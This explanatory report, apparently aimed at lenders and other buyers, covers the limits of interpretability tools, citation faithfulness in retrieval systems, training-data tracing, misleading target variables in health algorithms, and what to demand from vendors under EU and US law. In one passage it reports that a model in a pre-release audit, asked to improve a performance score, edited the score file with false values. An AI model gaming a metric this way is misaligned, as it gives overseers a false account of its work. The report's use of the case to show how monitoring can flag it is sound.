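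As a control, they represented each concept without using the J-lens, then split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside made up only 6 to 7% of the variation but produced most of the effect. They ran a similar comparison on questions that need an unspoken intermediate step. For example, to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model must first work out that the animal is a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6.

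| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest answers | Answer to a two-step question follows the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens pattern for the word | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row is a useful control. It suggests that the remainder had most of its small effect by changing the J-space.

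In another experiment, adapted from earlier research on introspection, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activity and asked what it noticed. While the model read the question, they switched on the pattern for a concept such as "lightning". Across 100 concepts, the model named the planted one in most trials. It rarely did so when they switched on only the part of the pattern outside the J-space, even at several times the strength.

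This is stronger evidence that the model can name a concept than that it can tell whether anyone planted one. When the researchers planted no concept but began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant". The J-lens had picked up "elephant" while the model was reading the question, so even this answer reflected something in the model's activity. But a user who saw only the reply would have taken it for a successful detection.

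Naming an active concept is also easier than explaining a decision. In the addition case, the model would have had to report how several features combined, which none of the swaps tested. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the study, see a parallel with people, who often invent reasons for choices they made automatically. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they add that there is still little evidence for this parallel in language models.

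### Information that a model uses without putting it into words

The J-space never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. To study the rest, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model used the language of the text in all three tasks, but only the first two depended on the part of its activity that it could report.

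In another test, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines in the right place, although no number appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear there, and the model correctly answered 46. When they changed those numbers, the model answered 65 but still broke its lines in the same place.

If a lending model reacts to spelling in this automatic way, its answer about whether spelling mistakes influenced a decision could be a guess. It could still correctly report that the application contains mistakes, because the question brings that fact into the J-space. Nobody has shown that spelling works like this in loan decisions, but it would fit the paired-input tests, in which formal or flawless English raised approval rates and the reasoning rarely mentioned it.

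The J-space can also contain things that a model recognises but leaves out of its answer. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, someone asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. As it wrote the false values, the J-lens showed "manipulation". A vendor could use this signal to choose cases for closer inspection. The signal alone proves little about causes, because in the Spanish test the name of the language appeared in the J-space about equally often whether or not it affected the task.

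When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active J-space patterns throughout a text, the model could still answer multiple-choice questions and judge whether a text was positive or negative, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its reasoning. The researchers think the model wrote down what it would otherwise have had to hold internally. This interpretation supports the argument that written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it.

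Swapping concepts inside the model worked less reliably than Anthropic's summary suggests. In the summary's example, a single swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. In the full test, which also covered months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, which a lender would care about most. The J-lens in its basic form also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it has no pattern for a phrase such as "debt-to-income ratio".

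Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, but the findings have some independent support. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, reports in the external commentary that he has reproduced the central claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He expects the J-lens to be useful but limited, mainly for suggesting hypotheses about odd behaviour, and is not convinced by every detail of the paper.

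### Cost, coverage and access

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are among the successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. When the method worked, the researchers usually understood the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting experiments to confirm it. At these rates, a lender with 1,000 refusals a month would get about 250 usable explanations, which would take specialists 250 to 500 hours, plus more time on the 750 cases that gave no satisfying insight. The researchers' results date from March 2025, and they expected the tools to become faster and more reliable. Loan files may also be harder or easier to trace than the prompts they used.

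A graph also explains only one token. In a loan decision, the word "refuse" may follow pages of written reasoning, and a graph for that word would not explain why the model wrote those pages. To find out whether a manager's note had slanted an earlier paragraph, an analyst would need graphs for the words in that paragraph.

The substitute model makes errors of its own. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on a small research model with 18 layers. They left out easy cases, in which the original model was at least 80% confident, and cases in which it was wrong. In the remaining cases, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time. When they study a single prompt, they add a correction that makes the two models' outputs agree exactly. But nobody can interpret the correction, and the two models may still reach the same output in different ways.

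The most serious gap for business decisions concerns attention, the part of a language model that moves information between places in the text. The graphs show what information moved but not why it came from that place. In one test, the model had to form an acronym from the name "National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly by directing attention, which their method does not explain. A manager's note could influence a loan decision in the same way, by directing attention to an old missed payment. The graph would then show the payment as a cause but not the note.

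For these reasons, a graph is much better at confirming a cause than at ruling one out. Lindsey and colleagues write that there is a significant chance of missing the computation that matters, and that a failure to find a problem should reassure people only very modestly. An auditor who finds that suppressing features for an applicant's religion reverses a refusal has strong evidence of discrimination. If the graph contains no such features, she has little more evidence that religion played no part than she had from seeing that the model's written reasoning didn't mention it.

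Less demanding methods give up some of this precision. Barez and colleagues note that probes, simple programs that detect whether a concept is present in a model's activity, mostly reveal correlations. They propose using the more demanding methods to collect examples of reasoning that did and did not cause an answer, then training a second model to tell them apart by their wording. They leave open whether such a model would work on new kinds of cases. Other researchers build language models with far fewer internal connections, which are easier to trace, in the spirit of Rudin's readable models. According to Barez and colleagues, these would have to be much larger than ordinary models to perform as well, which is impractical for now.

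All of these internal methods require the model's weights, the numbers that define it. A company that runs an open-weight model has them, and Anthropic has released code for the J-lens and a demonstration on open-weight models. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet depends on the vendor to do the analysis. Research on selected prompts and audits before a release are not a service that explains why a particular applicant was refused. A buyer who needs such explanations would have to get the vendor to agree to provide them and to run the intervention that tests whether the suspected cause changed the decision.

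## Tracing data sources and built-in assumptions

The finance staff Permenter and Bindels interviewed wanted to know the source of each figure and the assumptions behind it. A company can often find out both without analysing a model's internal activity, if someone has kept the right records.

Suppose a credit officer asks her bank's AI assistant how much of their income self-employed applicants may spend on debt. The assistant answers "40%" and cites the bank's lending manual. She could ask three questions about where the figure came from:

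- What did the vendor train the model on? The training text may have included other banks' manuals.
- Which documents did the software give the model for this answer?
- Which of those documents, if any, led the model to write 40%?

The documents supplied for an answer are the easiest to identify, because ordinary software selects them and can log its selections. The training data are usually secret. Finding out which document produced the 40% figure is harder still, because it requires evidence about what caused the system to give that figure.

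### How an answer gets its citations

Most assistants that cite documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection and passes what it finds to the language model. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe such a system, with Wikipedia as the collection:

1. The software cuts every page into passages of 100 tokens and puts the page's title at the start of each.
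2. When a question arrives, a fast keyword search picks 30 passages. It favours those that share words with the question, especially rare words.
3. A second, more careful program ranks the 30 again.
4. The software puts the top five into the prompt, together with the question.
5. The model predicts which passages are relevant and which it should cite. It then writes the answer, first without citations and then with them.

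The model receives only the passages retrieved from the collection. If it receives five and the current lending manual ranks sixth, behind passages from older editions, the model may give an outdated limit and accurately cite the old edition. Splitting documents into passages can also separate a rule from its exceptions. The model may then receive a 40% limit without the next sentence, which sets a lower limit for the self-employed.

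Some products add citations only after the model has written its answer, by searching for passages that agree with it. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, since a document found afterwards cannot have influenced the answer. A reader can't tell from the page whether a product does this.

### Citations that support a claim and citations that caused it

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement. A faithful citation must also point to a document that the model received and that affected what it wrote. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" based on its training, then finds a passage that supports this and cites it. The citation is correct, but the passage did not affect the answer. They call this post-rationalisation.

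This is harmless in the Berlin example but could cause harm with the lending manual. If the model learned during training that 40% is a common limit, it may write 40% and cite the manual because the manual happens to give the same figure. When the bank lowers its limit to 35%, the assistant might keep answering 40%, and the bank could not have foreseen this from the earlier, correct citations.

To look for post-rationalisation, the researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to give cited answers. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added each one to the end of a different document. Then they repeated the question. If the model now cites the altered document for that phrase, it is probably matching words.

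When the phrase was added to a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of the cases where its new answer contained the phrase (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is more than the experiment shows. The 57% is the rate at which the model cited documents altered to attract a citation, and the rate for ordinary citations could be much lower. A relevant document with the answer attached may also have influenced the second answer. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed the added text did not change how the model worked, and they tested only one model, from 2024. The experiment does show that a model can cite a document that merely contains the right words.

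A buyer can test its own system more directly. Wallat and colleagues note that if a citation is faithful, changing the relevant information in the document should change the answer or make the model rely on other evidence. The bank could put 35% in a test copy of its manual, remove the older editions and ask again. This is a paired-input test that changes the document instead of the applicant. If the answer is still 40%, the figure came from somewhere else, most likely the assistant's training.

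### How often citations support the claim

Most measurements of commercial products check only whether the cited page supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two sets of results for systems that search the web and write long reports. On a 2025 benchmark of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. At those rates, a report with 50 citations would contain 11 unsupported claims if Deep Research wrote it and three if Claude did. On a 2026 benchmark drawn from real use of Perplexity, a search product, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so the lower figure does not show that products got worse.

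*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages. The weakest point for every provider was whether the cited page supported the claim. This got worse when the models searched more, although the links and their relevance held steady. A manager who opens a citation and sees a page on the right topic therefore still has to find the sentence that supports the claim.

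The page itself may also be unreliable. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that four popular AI search engines cited AI-generated pages in answers about politics, health and the environment. It also cites earlier research suggesting that reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers more often than sites that spread misinformation do, which is one reason to worry about quality. A company that limits its assistant to its own approved documents avoids this problem, though not the others.

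### What a retrieval log can establish

The credit officer could ask the assistant whether it used the current manual. But its reply would also be generated text, and might be no more accurate than Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59. A model can even cite documents that do not exist. Wallat and colleagues note that early versions of ChatGPT, which had no search function, commonly invented titles and authors.

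A retrieval log is better evidence because the search software writes it before the model starts to answer. A useful log contains the question, the search terms, the time, the edition of each document, the ranking and the full text of the passages that went into the prompt, since a document may change or disappear before anyone investigates.

A complete log can also show that the search did not supply a particular text, which a model's written account cannot do. If the log for a wrong answer contains no passage from the current manual, the bank knows that it should repair the search, the ranking or the collection. If the log contains the right passage, the fault lies in how the model used it.

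The log cannot show which passages the model used. All five may have affected the answer, or none. The model may have taken the figure from its training or from an earlier message in the conversation, neither of which a log of searches would contain. The bank needs the log to recreate the original prompt. To find the cause, it can then remove or alter one passage at a time and run the model several times on each version.

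### Tracing an answer to the training data

If a figure came from training, an investigator would have to search the training text to find its source. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all the training data. For the largest model it covers, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

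OLMoTrace looks for passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the training data. To speed up the search, the developers sorted every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. The software can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries.

Many matches are trivial because phrases such as "at the end of the" are common. To filter these out, the tool multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each phrase and keeps the phrases with the lowest products. Four tokens that each make up 1% of the text give 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. If one of the four is a rare name that makes up a millionth of the text, the product is 10,000 times smaller, so the tool is much more likely to keep the phrase. For each remaining phrase, the tool fetches up to ten documents, then ranks them by how well they fit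 the conversation. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

In one example, OLMo correctly solved a mathematics competition problem, and the tool found one line of its calculation word for word in the training data. The model may have memorised the line, or it may have worked out the result and written it in the usual notation. Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat matching documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence that it is true.

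A failure to find a match proves little either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke up the matching text, and for longer snippets the true source no longer ranked first. If a model paraphrased a rule it had learned from another bank's manual, tracing would presumably miss the source in the same way.

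Influence estimates address the causal question. The influence of a training document *z* on an output *x* is the difference that leaving the document out would make:

$$I(z) = f_{D}(x) - f_{D \setminus z}(x)$$

The term *f* with the subscript *D* is the probability of the output after training on all the data, and the second term is its probability after training on everything except *z*. If the model writes "40%" with a probability of 0.70 after full training and 0.64 without a certain manual, the manual's influence is 0.06. For a small scoring model, the vendor can retrain without the records being tested. Nobody can retrain a large language model billions of times, so researchers estimate the difference from gradients, which measure how a small adjustment to the model would affect its errors. Liu and colleagues write that even these estimates take too much computation for training data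 of trillions of tokens.

Estimates of influence are also hard to check. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a method that needs less computation, used a test in which researchers train a language model further on a set of abstracts and pick out the facts it can state only afterwards. A method scores well if it finds the abstracts that express those facts, but an abstract can express a fact without being where the model learned it. Influence can also mislead when documents repeat each other. If 50 websites copied the same manual, removing any one would change almost nothing, so each would get an influence near zero even though the model learned the manual's rule from them together.

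Both approaches require the training data, and influence estimates normally require the model's weights too. A vendor of a closed model could run OLMoTrace on its own data, but its customers can't. The training-data summaries that EU law requires from some vendors don't solve this, because they don't include the full text to search. If the bank suspects that its assistant's 40% figure came from training, it can use the altered manual to confirm that the figure did not come from its own documents, but it can't find the original source.

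### Assumptions that come before any decision

Even a complete list of sources would leave out the choices developers make before a system processes its first case. For a scoring model, the most important are the target variable, the population and period of the training data, the treatment of missing values, and the threshold.

Two vendors may both sell a "probability of default". One counts borrowers who fall 90 days behind within a year, while the other counts anyone who misses a payment within two years. The same applicant might get 4% from the first vendor and 11% from the second, and both figures could be accurate. A lender that switched from the first vendor to the second but kept its threshold would start refusing people it used to approve.

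The population matters because a lender's records show repayment only for people it approved, so a model trained on them has no outcomes for people like those the lender refused. The period matters because borrowers who managed their debts when interest rates were low may not manage them after rates rise. Missing data can also mislead. If the software stores an unknown starting date as zero months in the job, it treats an applicant who left the field blank as newly hired. An attribution would accurately show that her short employment counted against her, but not that the zero came from a blank field.

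### When cost stood in for health

A well-known example of a misleading target variable comes from American healthcare. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial system that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are meant for people with complex health needs, but the system predicts how much a patient's care will cost in the coming year.

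The researchers examined 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

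The system did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The disparity arose because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, on average $1,801 a year less for the same number of chronic illnesses. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' need. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the spending gap to barriers such as poverty, transport and distrust of the health system, and to how doctors treat Black patients.

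To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Both figures describe the make-up of the selected group, though people often quote them as the share of Black patients who get help.

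The simulation also used the patients' actual illnesses, which no system can know in advance. The researchers' other experiment is a better guide to what a new model could do. They trained three models on the same kind of data and changed only the target variable:

| Target variable | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
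|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it selected. It also made the model better at finding sick patients and worse at finding expensive ones. Which model is best depends on the programme's purpose, which is for the hospital to decide.

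Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health within each band.

An explanation of one patient's score would not have exposed the problem. In an invented example, two patients have the same illnesses, and the average predicted cost in the reference group is $8,000. The first patient spent a lot on care last year. Her attribution adds $3,000 for her illnesses and $2,000 for past spending, for a prediction of $13,000. The second had trouble getting to appointments and spent little. Her attribution adds $3,000 for her illnesses and subtracts $2,000 for past spending, for a prediction of $9,000.

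Both attributions are faithful. An alert doctor might wonder why low spending should count against a sick patient, but she could not learn from a single chart that this happens more often to Black patients. A paired-input test that changed only the patient's race would show no effect, because race is not an input. The problem is the use of cost as a measure of need, and an explanation of how the model predicted cost leaves that choice unexamined.

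The researchers found the problem because they knew the target variable and had separate records of the patients' health. They write that outsiders without a system's training data, objective and method "can only guess" why a disparity arises. The manufacturer repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

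Buyers may not need millions of records to run such a check. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used data from 1,024 patients to compare the same three target variables, and reports that its method can identify the least biased of them from samples of that size. But buyers still need to know what the vendor's model predicts, and they need data that more closely measure what they care about.

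### A sepsis warning that relied on doctors' suspicions

The target variable also affected how accurate a product from Epic Systems appeared. Epic, which sells medical records software to a large share of American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that warns of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, which would be 0.5 by chance. They found 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It raised an alert for 18% of all stays, and the patient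 had sepsis in only about one in eight of those.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, does not accuse Epic of miscalculating but explains that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic's developers had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had set the start of sepsis at the moment a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, but a warning is most useful before they do. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of public health authorities and ignored scores produced after a doctor had acted.

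Including antibiotics among the model's inputs made this worse. A patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. An attribution that listed "antibiotics ordered" as the main reason for an alert would have been faithful to the model, and a doctor might have taken it as a sensible clinical reason.

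Results at other hospitals varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found an average of 0.65 across three studies with over 900,000 cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside results ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. Epic's figures may therefore have been accurate for some hospitals but not for others. Wong and colleagues, quoted in McKnight's Senior Living, criticised the industry's "confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents".

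Epic released a rebuilt model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems on 227,091 hospital visits. The model scored 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported, and it beat the old model at every site. It remained useful when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Yet in August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

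The new study also shows how much the model's results depend on thresholds and missing data. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would need to alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait until 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, the same model would miss more cases.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient's blood count was not yet available. They therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour, who made up 10 to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan they made up 30%, so the model gave a usable warning in about 42% of all cases (60% of the remaining 70%). No system could have warned doctors much earlier about the excluded patients, but hospital staff who read "60%" would probably assume it includes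 them.

Even the researchers' definition of sepsis depends partly on what doctors do. It requires a laboratory culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so it counts patients with untreated sepsis as not having had it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which would be hard to avoid without having doctors review thousands of files by hand.

### Assumptions that outputs do not reveal

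A buyer can discover some assumptions by testing. It can find a threshold by submitting a series of slightly stronger applications, or leave a field blank and see what happens to the score. Outputs alone do not reveal the following, so the developers have to write them down:

- the exact target variable, who recorded it, and when the outcome counts as having started
- what the target stands in for, and which alternatives the developers considered
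- whom the training data cover, and whom they leave out, such as applicants the lender refused
- the period in which the data were collected
- how the developers filled gaps in the training data, and which cases they excluded when they measured accuracy
- why they chose the threshold, including how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed case

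## What a buyer can ask of a vendor

A buyer has to get these facts from the vendor, and how likely it is to succeed depends on what it asks for. Some answers are already in the vendor's files, some require a new test, and others would expose assets the vendor wants to protect. No vendor can yet answer one common request about large models.

| Request | Examples | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts on file | Target variable, data categories and dates, licences, tested population, error rates by group, version history | Yes, if the vendor kept records |
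| New test results | Decisions on the buyer's own cases, effect of changing a stated reason | Often yes, perhaps for a fee |
| Continuing access | Permission to test, decision logs, notice of changes | Negotiable, mainly before signing |
| The vendor's main assets | Full training data, weights, original reasoning text | Usually no |
| A complete causal account of one decision by a large model | Every factor behind a refusal and how the factors combined | No vendor can supply it |

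### Facts on file

A company that built its own scoring model had to choose a target variable, collect data and measure errors, so it can answer questions about them without new research. But many products have more than one developer. A firm that sells a screening tool for job applications may have written the instructions and run the tests, but rent the language model from OpenAI or Anthropic. It has to pass on questions about the model's training data, so a buyer should first ask who made which part. A request for facts could read:

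> For the version you are offering us, please state the exact outcome the model predicts and the period over which you measured it. List the categories of training data, the dates they cover, your right to use them, and any groups of people you left out. For each group in your latest test, give the number of cases, wrong approvals and wrong refusals. List every change since that test. If you leave out any of these items, please tell us whether you don't have it or won't share it.

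A confidentiality agreement may help a buyer obtain information that the vendor is withholding, but not information the vendor never recorded.

Overall accuracy can hide poor results for a smaller group. Suppose a vendor tests its model on 9,000 applicants from one group and 1,000 from another, and reports that it is right in 92% of cases. The model could be right for 93% of the first group and only 83% of the second. Each rate is more reliable when it is based on more cases. With 1,000 applicants, the 83% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way, but with 50 applicants the margin would be about 10 points.

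Lenders should also ask how the vendor counted wrong refusals. The vendor can find them only among people whom its model would have refused but some lender approved, and these people may differ from applicants whom every lender turned down.

### Results the vendor can produce by testing

Even an accurate test report describes the vendor's cases, and the buyer's customers may be different. A buyer can ask for a test on its own files:

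> Before we sign, please run the attached 500 pairs of applications through the version and settings we would use, submitting each application twice. Send us every score, decision and stated reason, as well as the averages. Then take 50 refusals, change the factor given as the main reason in each file to a value typical of approved applicants, and report how many decisions change.

The pairs and repeat submissions make up a paired-input test, and the final part tests the stated reasons. If the system gives debt as the reason for all 50 refusals and approves 40 of the applicants once their debt is lower, its reasons are a fairly good guide to its behaviour. If it approves only five, the reasons may be false, or most of the applicants may have had a second problem that was enough for a refusal by itself. Correcting both problems in the same file would help show which explanation is right.

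A vendor wants good results and could adjust its system to the case files it receives, so the buyer can hold back a second set and run it themselves during a trial. The buyer should remove applicants' names and account numbers from the files unless the test needs them. The contract should forbid the vendor to train on the files, since a model may do better on cases it has already seen.

### Access for tests, logs and notice of changes

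One good test does not cover later versions, so the buyer also needs rights that last as long as the contract. A clause could read:

> We, or an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement, may submit test cases at the normal price and share the results with our regulator. For every decision, you will record the full input, the model version, the settings, any documents the system retrieved, the output and the time, and you will let us export these records. You will give us 60 days' notice of any change to the model, its instructions or its thresholds, and keep the old version running during that time so that we can compare the two.

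The clause covers instructions and thresholds because a vendor can alter decisions by changing either one, without replacing the model. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, for example, adding a company description to the prompt was enough to create differences between groups. A vendor that rents its model may be unable to promise 60 days' notice, because the model's developer sets the retirement date, but the vendor can still promise to pass on any notice promptly.

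Unless the contract gives the buyer the right to test the system, the vendor's standard terms may restrict testing. Some software contracts forbid customers to publish performance results, and a broadly worded clause could discourage a bank from showing its test results to an auditor.

### What vendors refuse and what they cannot supply

Vendors rarely hand over their full training data, and a buyer could do little with trillions of tokens. Vendors are more likely to answer a narrow question. A bank, for example, could ask whether the data included its confidential manual, or the questions from a test whose score the vendor advertises.

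A buyer can usefully ask for the weights of a small scoring model, but would need specialists to make much use of a large language model's weights. A buyer who has specialists can choose an open-weight model instead.

Losing access to the original reasoning text is serious because a summary can leave out a factor that the original mentions. The buyer can ask the vendor to keep the originals of disputed decisions for an independent auditor. If the vendor advertises a disclosure rate, the buyer should ask for the rate in the summaries that the buyer's staff will read.

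No vendor can yet fully explain what caused a large model to make a particular decision. Even Anthropic's researchers, with full access to Claude 3.5 Haiku, could trace only part of how it reached its answers. A vendor can give a full explanation if the system is a points table or a short list of rules.

When a customer disputes a language model's refusal, the vendor could instead report how particular changes to the input affect the result. Suppose the vendor runs the applicant's file 100 times unchanged and gets 90 refusals, then runs it 100 times without the branch manager's note and gets 35. The bank then knows that the note mattered in this case, but not what else did. If a salesperson promises a full explanation, the buyer should ask how the vendor finds the causes and how often its method misses one.

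### What EU law adds

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act gives buyers of high-risk systems a right to many of the facts on this list. The vendor must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, and how the buyer can collect its logs. Only "when appropriate" must the instructions cover performance for particular groups and relevant information about the training and test data, and only "where applicable" must they describe the system's ability to help explain its outputs. A reluctant vendor could use these qualifications to say very little on these points.

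The EU has postponed Article 13 along with other duties, so lenders and employers cannot rely on it before 2 December 2027. They can already copy its list of required information into a contract and leave out the qualifications.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new models have had to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own AI systems. For models released before that date, developers have until August 2027. A bank that builds a lending assistant on such a model can therefore ask for the documentation, but a bank that buys a finished assistant depends on its vendor to pass the information on.

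The EU's voluntary code of practice has a Model Documentation Form with fields including permitted uses, the model's design and the origin of its data. The form marks which items go to regulators and which go to companies building on the model. Those companies receive less detail about the data than regulators do.

Developers must also publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. They must name the large public datasets they used, state whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data, and describe how they dealt with copyright. Large developers must also list the top 10% of scraped domains by the amount of content taken. A publisher could learn from this list that its site was probably a source, but could not use it to link a particular answer to the site.

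The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that builds on a model can lodge a complaint if it thinks the developer has broken the rules, so a small firm has another option when a developer ignores its questions.

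### California's training-data summaries

California's AB 2013 has required public summaries of training data since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, so it does not apply to an ordinary credit score. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains that developers must address 12 topics. These include:

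- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- the kinds of data and the approximate number of data points
- whether the data contain personal information or material under copyright or other intellectual property rights
- when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
- whether the developer cleaned the data or used synthetic data

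The law covers releases since the start of 2022, and a developer must also publish a summary before a substantial update. It sets no penalties of its own, but California could enforce it through its unfair competition law.

OpenAI's summary shows how little a developer may reveal under these headings. According to Popular AI, it groups the data for all of OpenAI's systems into broad categories: public material, partnership data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the start of collection as around 2018.

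The categories in this description cover OpenAI's systems together, so a lender cannot tell which sources went into the model it uses. "Public material" could include another bank's lending manual or an outdated article about one. The 2018 date shows how far back collection goes, but the lender also needs to know how recent the data are, in case a rule has changed. Because the description mentions user information, the lender should settle in the contract whether OpenAI may train on its applicants' files.

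xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also names only broad groups of sources. It published its summary while asking a court to block the law. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company also claims that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that it is too vague.

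In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. But he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). The ruling does not establish that the law is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) points out.

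xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of its arguments, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports, but they had published no decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now. Buyers can use the summaries in the meantime, but should put any facts they depend on into their contracts in case xAI eventually wins.

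### American rules for banks, agencies and hospitals

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methods. Under the guidance, it is still sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and to keep comparing its outputs with real outcomes.

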